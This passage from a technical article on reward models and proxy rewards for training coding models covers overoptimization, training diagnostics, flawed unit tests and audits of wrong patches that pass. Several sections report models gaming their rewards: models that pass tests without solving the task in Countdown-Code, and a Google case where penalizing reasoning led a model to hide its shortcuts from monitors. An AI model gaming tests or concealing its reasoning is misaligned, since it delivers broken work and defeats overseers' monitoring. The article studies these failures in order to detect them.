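The final version, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Flash's share of solved issues from 51.6% to 62.0%. Its AUC on these attempts was 0.783, close to the 0.776 of an older reward model from the SWE-Gym project, but picking with the older model solved only 51.2% of issues, no better than a single attempt. Shum and colleagues computed the AUC over all 16,000 attempts together, so a model can score well by recognizing easy issues. The older model's limit of 32,000 tokens may also explain some of the gap in solved issues. Best-of-k is worth measuring alongside AUC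 because it compares attempts at the same issue.

### Training with SWE-RM

For the training experiment, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result. The reward is 1 plus the score for an attempt that resolves the issue, the score alone for a finished attempt that fails, and the score minus 0.5 for an unfinished attempt. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares attempts within a group.

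With this combined reward, the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a single attempt, compared with 51.8% when tests were the only reward. The difference of three points is 15 issues, so chance may account for some of it, but the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
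|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt, but using it as the reward in training gave far worse results. It also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from calibration.

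Training on SWE-RM's score alone led to faster progress than training on the tests at first, but weaker progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores. The combined reward had no gate, so a failed attempt could earn almost as much as a successful one. When Fan and colleagues added their reasoning score without a gate, it quickly saturated. SWE-RM may have held up better because it reads the patch and the output of the agent's commands, which are harder to fake than an explanation.

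### Why a good proxy can still fail

A check before training tests the proxy on programs from the starting policy. Training then makes programs with high proxy scores more common, including kinds that were too rare to affect the check.

Suppose one program in 10,000 uses a trick that never works but that the proxy scores at 0.99, and every other program scores 0.4. A check on 16,000 programs would contain one or two examples of the trick, too few to change the AUC noticeably. If the policy then trains on this score with a KL penalty of weight w, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each program a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / w). The trick would appear in 3.5% of programs with w = 0.1 and in 93% with w = 0.05.

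Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance changes as this pressure increases. They let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against those. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it, among other things.

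The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, this is exp(1.5), or about 4.5:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

In this example, the policy achieves about 80% of the possible gain at a divergence of 4 and the rest only at a divergence of 20. Stopping early therefore loses little compared with overshooting. At a divergence of 20, the policy's outputs are typically e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, so no sample from the starting model could cover them.

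*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can safely move given the data used to train the proxy. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in that data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Their results fitted the predicted shape closely. The experiments used a wide mix of prompts and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so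 the formula can't set a stopping point for a code model.

Shum and colleagues' data experiments show signs of the same effect for code. With reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts, the share of issues solved could fall as k increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt with a very high score. Plotting the solved share against k is therefore a useful check before training. Aouad and colleagues use log k − (k − 1)/k for the divergence of best-of-k from the original policy, and this is only 2.5 at k = 32. Reinforcement learning often moves the policy much further, so a proxy is unlikely to remain reliable during training if the curve turns down by k = 32.

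Another useful check is to score programs from models that supplied none of the proxy's training data. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a reward model that predicts whether a new unit test will run and be useful. The machine-written tests in its training data came from one model, and a separate evaluation set was built from the output of several others, including GPT-5. Such programs are less familiar to the proxy than its own training data, though they are still not the ones that reinforcement learning would find.

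### What to plot during training

The most important plot shows the proxy score and the held-out pass rate together. The other measurements help explain why the two have diverged.

| Measurement | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Rises as fast for failing programs as for passing ones | The policy is learning what the proxy likes, not what works |
| Held-out pass rate | Stalls or falls while the proxy score rises | Drift |
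| Program length | Grows without more passes | Padding, especially if the reward adds up line scores |
| Program length | Drops suddenly | Empty or unfinished answers that contain nothing to penalize |
| Comment share | Grows along with the line scores | The proxy scores comments too highly |
| Closeness to the reference | Rises while the held-out pass rate is flat | Copying the form of known solutions, or memorizing them |
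| Variety of solutions | Falls while the pass rate is flat | The policy is settling on one style that scores well |

Developers can measure variety by replacing all names in the programs for one problem with placeholders, then counting the different syntax trees. Variety can fall because the policy has found a reliable method and repeats it, so a fall is more worrying on problems the policy still fails.

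The training tests already run on every program, so recomputing the AUC throughout the run takes almost no extra compute. A falling AUC is an early warning that the policy may be exploiting the proxy, but it isn't proof. The AUC can also fall because the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, and its remaining failures are harder to tell from working programs. In either case, the proxy has become less useful.

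These plots show that a habit is spreading, but not whether the reward is causing it. To find out, developers can check whether programs with more comments tend to get higher advantages than other programs for the same problem. If they do, the updates are making comments more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

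### When to stop or refresh the proxy

The stopping rule is best written before the run, because a rising total reward is easy to mistake for progress. A reasonable rule is to stop when the proxy score rises at two evaluations in a row but the held-out pass rate does not. The evaluation has to be large enough to detect a change in the pass rate. With one program for each of 500 problems and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a two-point drop may be due to chance. Sampling eight programs per problem reduces the part of this error that comes from the policy's random choices.

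After stopping training, developers should go back to the last good checkpoint, since Wang's agents did not recover when the proxy was removed after the collapse. If they choose that checkpoint by its held-out pass rate, they need a second set of held-out problems for the final result. Otherwise they may pick a checkpoint that scored well by chance and report too high a pass rate.

Developers can refresh a learned proxy by collecting programs from the latest checkpoints, labeling them by running tests, and retraining the proxy on the old and new data together. The new proxy's scores are not comparable with the old one's, so it should also score saved programs from earlier checkpoints before anyone compares scores across checkpoints. It should also pass the AUC and calibration checks again. Similarity rewards have nothing to retrain, so developers can instead change the comparison, put the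 reward behind a gate, or remove it.

### Reading a sample log

The log below is invented. The policy receives test results plus an average line score from a PRM, and the evaluation uses eight programs for each of 500 held-out problems. The AUC is computed within each problem on the checkpoint's own programs, then averaged across problems. Variety is the number of different trees among the eight programs.

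| Step | Proxy score | Held-out pass rate | Lines | Comment share | Similarity to reference | Variety | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 30% | 22 | 8% | 0.41 | 6.1 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 35% | 23 | 8% | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 38% | 24 | 10% | 0.46 | 5.2 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 38% | 31 | 21% | 0.45 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 34% | 39 | 34% | 0.43 | 2.4 | 0.54 |

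Up to step 200, the proxy score and the pass rate rise together, and program length hardly changes. Similarity rises slightly, but this is not a concern because more of the programs work.

Drift appears between steps 200 and 300, when the proxy score makes its largest jump so far but the pass rate stays at 38%. The comment share doubles over the same steps, which suggests that the added comments are raising the score. By step 400, programs are 15 lines longer than at step 200, and about 11 of those lines are comments. Similarity falls slightly, so the policy isn't copying reference solutions. The AUC of 0.54 means the PRM now barely separates working programs from broken ones.

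The stopping rule would end this run at step 400, the second evaluation without an improvement. The AUC gave an earlier sign, dropping from 0.77 to 0.72 by step 200 while the pass rate was still rising. A sensible next move would be to return to step 200, remove comments before scoring, and retrain the PRM with programs from steps 300 and 400. If the proxy score then rose again but the pass rate did not, comments would not have been the only problem.

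### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reading the model's written reasoning can also show that it is exploiting a reward. For example, the reasoning may include an explicit plan to write code that handles only the inputs in the tests. This method stops working if training teaches the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning.

In October 2026, Google reported a case of this in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the case, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

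During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

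In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Rewarding good reasoning may create the same pressure as penalizing bad reasoning. A scorer that rewards sound explanations will presumably give a low score to an open plan to cheat the tests. Fan and colleagues' hard gate wouldn't prevent this, because a program that successfully cheats still passes the tests and so qualifies for the reasoning score. The policy would then get the highest reward by cheating and describing the program as an honest solution. They did not measure whether this happened.

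Developers who want to use the reasoning to detect shortcuts should therefore keep it out of the reward. They should check what text each scorer receives, since a model that grades the final program may also receive the reasoning. They can still use the shortcuts they find in the reasoning to repair the tests or the proxy, but penalizing the model for mentioning shortcuts would make later ones harder to find.

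## When the tests are the faulty measure

Comparing a proxy with test results is only useful if the tests are right. Dai and colleagues largely assume they are. They note that a model can reach the right answer to a math problem through faulty reasoning, so checking the steps is essential. But coding problems usually come with several unit tests, and Dai and colleagues think incorrect code is unlikely to pass them all.

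Even if tests reject nearly every wrong program, many of the programs that pass and earn a reward can still be wrong. Suppose a test suite accepts 2% of wrong programs. If a policy solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 66% are wrong, because it writes 99 wrong programs for every correct one.

### Wrong programs that pass

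One way to find such programs is to add tests, as the EvalPlus project did in 2023 for HumanEval and MBPP. It generated new inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones, discarded invalid inputs, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). The larger suites exposed errors that the original HumanEval tests had missed.

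In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for the code around each fix, then write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write further tests to catch those patches. They reran 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and 2,184 failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original test tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types of password to text.

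Added tests can be faulty too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the reference fix. They corrected these tests, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. The tests added by an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The share of wrong programs that an audit finds therefore depends heavily on how thorough its tests are.

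Two audits from November 2026 examined training data instead of benchmark results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks. It counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that previously worked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined attempts that developers had used to train two open coding agents. Rajan ran each patch and the reference fix on the same inputs, and had a language model judge the patches that behaved differently on a case the issue described.

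| Audit | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | 599, on tasks where it had found weak tests | 28.4% |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584, on tasks where it had found weak tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 1,854 | 26.1% |
| Rajan, SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |

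The last two audits cover mostly different errors, so the lower rate doesn't refute the higher one. Both rates are uncertain. Two of the SWE-Gym researchers each reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed with the verdict on only 10, the other on 12, so the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because the audit left another 37.3% of passing patches undecided. For the SWE-smith data, the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews were counted, and no person labeled any of the cases.

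Wrong passes also occurred on easier tasks. In SWE-Gym, they made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty. Perhaps a model's wrong patches for easier tasks are closer to being right, so the tests miss more of them.

Revising code to pass a particular set of tests can add more incorrect patches that pass than correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models revised their patches using generated tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed these tests from 229 to 251. But the number that passed these tests and failed the benchmark's withheld tests also rose, from 50 to 64, so the number that passed both sets grew by only 8. For GPT-4o, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but only 9 more passed both sets. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, but training on test results also pushes models towards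 passing the tests, over many more attempts.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject working code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 benchmark tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a correct fix that used another name would fail before its behaviour was tested.

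The 138 tasks were selected hard cases, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Many results in earlier sections come from SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks affect all methods in a comparison, but they are another reason not to read much into gaps of one or two points.

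Training sets have been checked less. A task is usually included if the original code fails the tests and the reference fix passes, but other correct fixes might still fail. Zhang and colleagues had two language models compare every check in SWE-Gym's new tests with the task description. When a model flagged a check as too narrow, they had models write an alternative fix that followed the description, and counted an error only if that fix failed the tests. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one such error.

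The errors were concentrated in the tasks that developers most want to help the model solve. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On such tasks, the lack of a learning signal comes at least partly from the tests. Adding the missing requirement to the descriptions of some faulty tasks led the model to solve them 2.1 more times in eight attempts on average. In one case, one added sentence raised the count from zero to seven.

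These figures come from one model and one dataset, and they depend on language models to judge which fixes are reasonable. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the verdicts, agreed that the description left the detail open for 33 of 45 flagged checks.

Adding tests to catch wrong programs can also make correct programs fail. On one training problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.52%.

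### What faulty tests do to training

A task whose tests reject every reasonable fix mostly wastes compute, because GRPO learns nothing from a group where every program fails. Tasks where some correct fixes pass and others fail do more harm. In one SWE-Gym task, the description specifies a warning but not its wording, and the test requires the exact sentence from the original project. Every program in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore favoured reproducing the sentence, which a policy could do from memory if the project was in its pretraining data.

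Discarding tasks that the policy never solves doesn't fix this. In the same sample, it would remove 40% of the tasks with narrow tests, but only 4% of the groups through which such tasks influenced training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks. The table gives pass@1, averaged over three runs per set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
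|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Checked for narrow tests | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Checked, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on tasks checked for narrow tests gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks, although the two sets of tasks were the same size and similarly difficult. On each benchmark, results from individual runs on the two sets overlapped. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every run on the checked tasks gained more than every run on the original ones.

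Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference. The added tests covered about a quarter of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, so most of the errors remained. The benchmarks' own tests also accepted wrong patches, so the benchmark scores couldn't show whether the policy had learned to write fewer of them.

Other experiments suggest that weak tests do matter. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plausible but wrong patch would earn full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks, and reports better held-out results after strengthening weak tests. Its comparison used single runs, but it strengthened the tests for far more tasks. For contest problems, *CodeContests+* (2025) found that better training tests improved LiveCodeBench results. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) deliberately mixed problems with faulty tests into the training data.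 With weak tests, accuracy dropped suddenly partway through the run, and tests that failed correct code were also harmful.

### When the proxy and the tests disagree

Either the proxy or the tests can be wrong, so developers need a rule for deciding which to trust. The earlier task of returning the largest item of a list illustrates the four possible cases. Suppose the proxy is similarity to the reference loop, and the tests have two faults. None of the test lists has its largest item at the end, and the tests require an `IndexError` for an empty list, although the task description doesn't specify one. The reference loop happens to raise that error.

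| Similarity | Training tests | Example | Which to believe | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passed | Loop over `items[:-1]`, which skips the last item | The tests, provisionally | Run new inputs and compare the results with the description |
| High | Failed | Loop with the comparison reversed | The tests, if the description supports the failed check | Read the failed check against the description |
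| Low | Passed | `return sorted(items)[-1]` | The tests | Run new inputs, written by someone who hasn't seen the program |
| Low | Failed | `return max(items)` | Neither, until someone has checked the tests | See whether the tests accept other correct solutions |

Following the tests gives the right answer in the middle two cases, where the signals disagree. In the other two, both signals are wrong. The loop that skips the last item fails on `[1, 2, 3]`. The program with `max` is correct, but it raises a `ValueError` for an empty list. The similarity score can't be used to show that the test is too narrow, because the score and the test both come from the reference solution and share its incidental choices.

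A score's disagreements with the tests are more informative when the score doesn't depend on the reference or the tests. If a model that reads the code gives a passing program a low score, the program may have exploited a gap in the tests. If the model gives a failing program a high score, the test may be too narrow. These models also often overrate broken code, so a disagreement justifies running another check but not overruling the tests.

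### SWE-TRACE's case against relying on tests

In *SWE-TRACE* (April 2026), Han and colleagues argue for a learned reward by pointing to the faults of tests. They describe a test result as the true result plus an error. The error comes partly from flaky tests, which can give different results for the same code, and partly from tests that leave out some of the intended behaviour. They also object that every passing attempt gets the same reward, whether the agent found the bug directly or spent many steps on useless checks.

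Their reward model scores each finished attempt from 0 to 1 against a rubric written for the issue, which also sets a reasonable number of steps. The reward combines this score, s, with the test result:

reward for failing = (1 − γ) · s

reward for passing = γ + (1 − γ) · s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1, so every passing attempt gets a higher reward than any failing one. With γ = 0.7, for example, failing attempts get at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7.

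On SWE-bench Verified, adding the rubric score raised the share of issues solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The gains are close to the three points that SWE-RM added to test results.

The reward can address the second objection better than the first. Suppose a wrong patch passes and scores 0.1 on the rubric, while a correct one fails a narrow test and scores 0.9. With γ = 0.7, the wrong patch gets 0.73 and the correct one 0.27, so the wrong patch still ranks higher because of the test errors. The rubric can help if every attempt passes, because GRPO then compares the attempts by their rubric scores alone and may discourage a wrong patch.

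The reward model also trained partly on pairs in which one attempt passed the tests and the other failed, so it may have learned some of the tests' errors. The evaluation used the benchmark's existing tests, so it doesn't show whether the policy wrote fewer wrong patches that pass. The lower token use suggests at least part of the gain came from more efficient work.

### Measuring passing and solving separately

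For most software tasks, it is hard to determine whether a program truly solves the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where this is easy. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The task is set up as a small coding project with a test, and the training reward depends on passing that test. A separate check, which is not used in training, compares the expression with the original puzzle, so the researchers could count how often a model passed the test without solving the puzzle.

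The researchers deliberately left the test exploitable. When they trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat. In about 60% of its final attempts, one of the two, a 3-billion-parameter model, passed the test without solving the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, as developers often do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, now cheated in 96% of its final attempts at the most stable sampling setting. Its test reward rose while its rate of solving the puzzle collapsed, which is the same pattern as drift, with the test as the proxy.

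Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after this fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate also stayed close to zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and had another model look for cheating among the solutions that passed them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these solutions flagged as cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

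These rates come from small models in an environment with a known loophole. Late-2026 figures for recent models on public benchmarks are much lower. Rajan reports that a model review judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches on the DeepSWE leaderboard wrong, or 0.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the figure was 4 of 142 passing attempts, or 2.8%. These figures include honest mistakes, so the share of passes that came from cheating is probably lower. They don't count failed attempts to cheat.

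Tests with a low rate can still be easy to exploit. When Rajan asked a model to look for wrong patches that would pass, it found them for 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and 23 of 100 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever earns reward, so a long training run on the same tests may produce a higher rate than the one measured in finished models.

### When a second signal helps

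A proxy catches more of these cases when its errors are independent of the tests' errors. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs and a proxy overrates 20% of them. If the errors are independent, only 1% of wrong programs get past both. If the proxy learned from the same tests, it may overrate exactly the programs that the tests accept, and up to 5% get past both. The line labels of Dai and colleagues have this weakness because they come from test results.

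Independent judges also make many mistakes. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 records of coding work, about half of which contained cheating. The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several. The score averages performance on cheating and honest records. Newer models may do better, but with scores like these a judge is more useful for choosing which programs to inspect than for setting rewards.

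Gating the proxy reward on passing the tests protects the proxy from exploitation, but it also makes errors in the tests matter more. A wrong program that passes gets both the test reward and the proxy reward, while a correct program that fails a narrow test gets neither, however well the proxy scores it. Selecting training examples by test result has the same problem, which is how the cheating examples got into the fine-tuning data for Countdown-Code.

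It may therefore be better to check the tests before building a proxy to compensate for them, starting with the tasks that the policy never solves. This doesn't always require a full audit. When Claude Opus 5.5 read each SWE-Gym task once, without running any code, its judgment of whether the tests were narrow matched the full audit's for 91% of tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's judgment matched the audit's for 95%. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training on tasks selected this way would bring the same gains.
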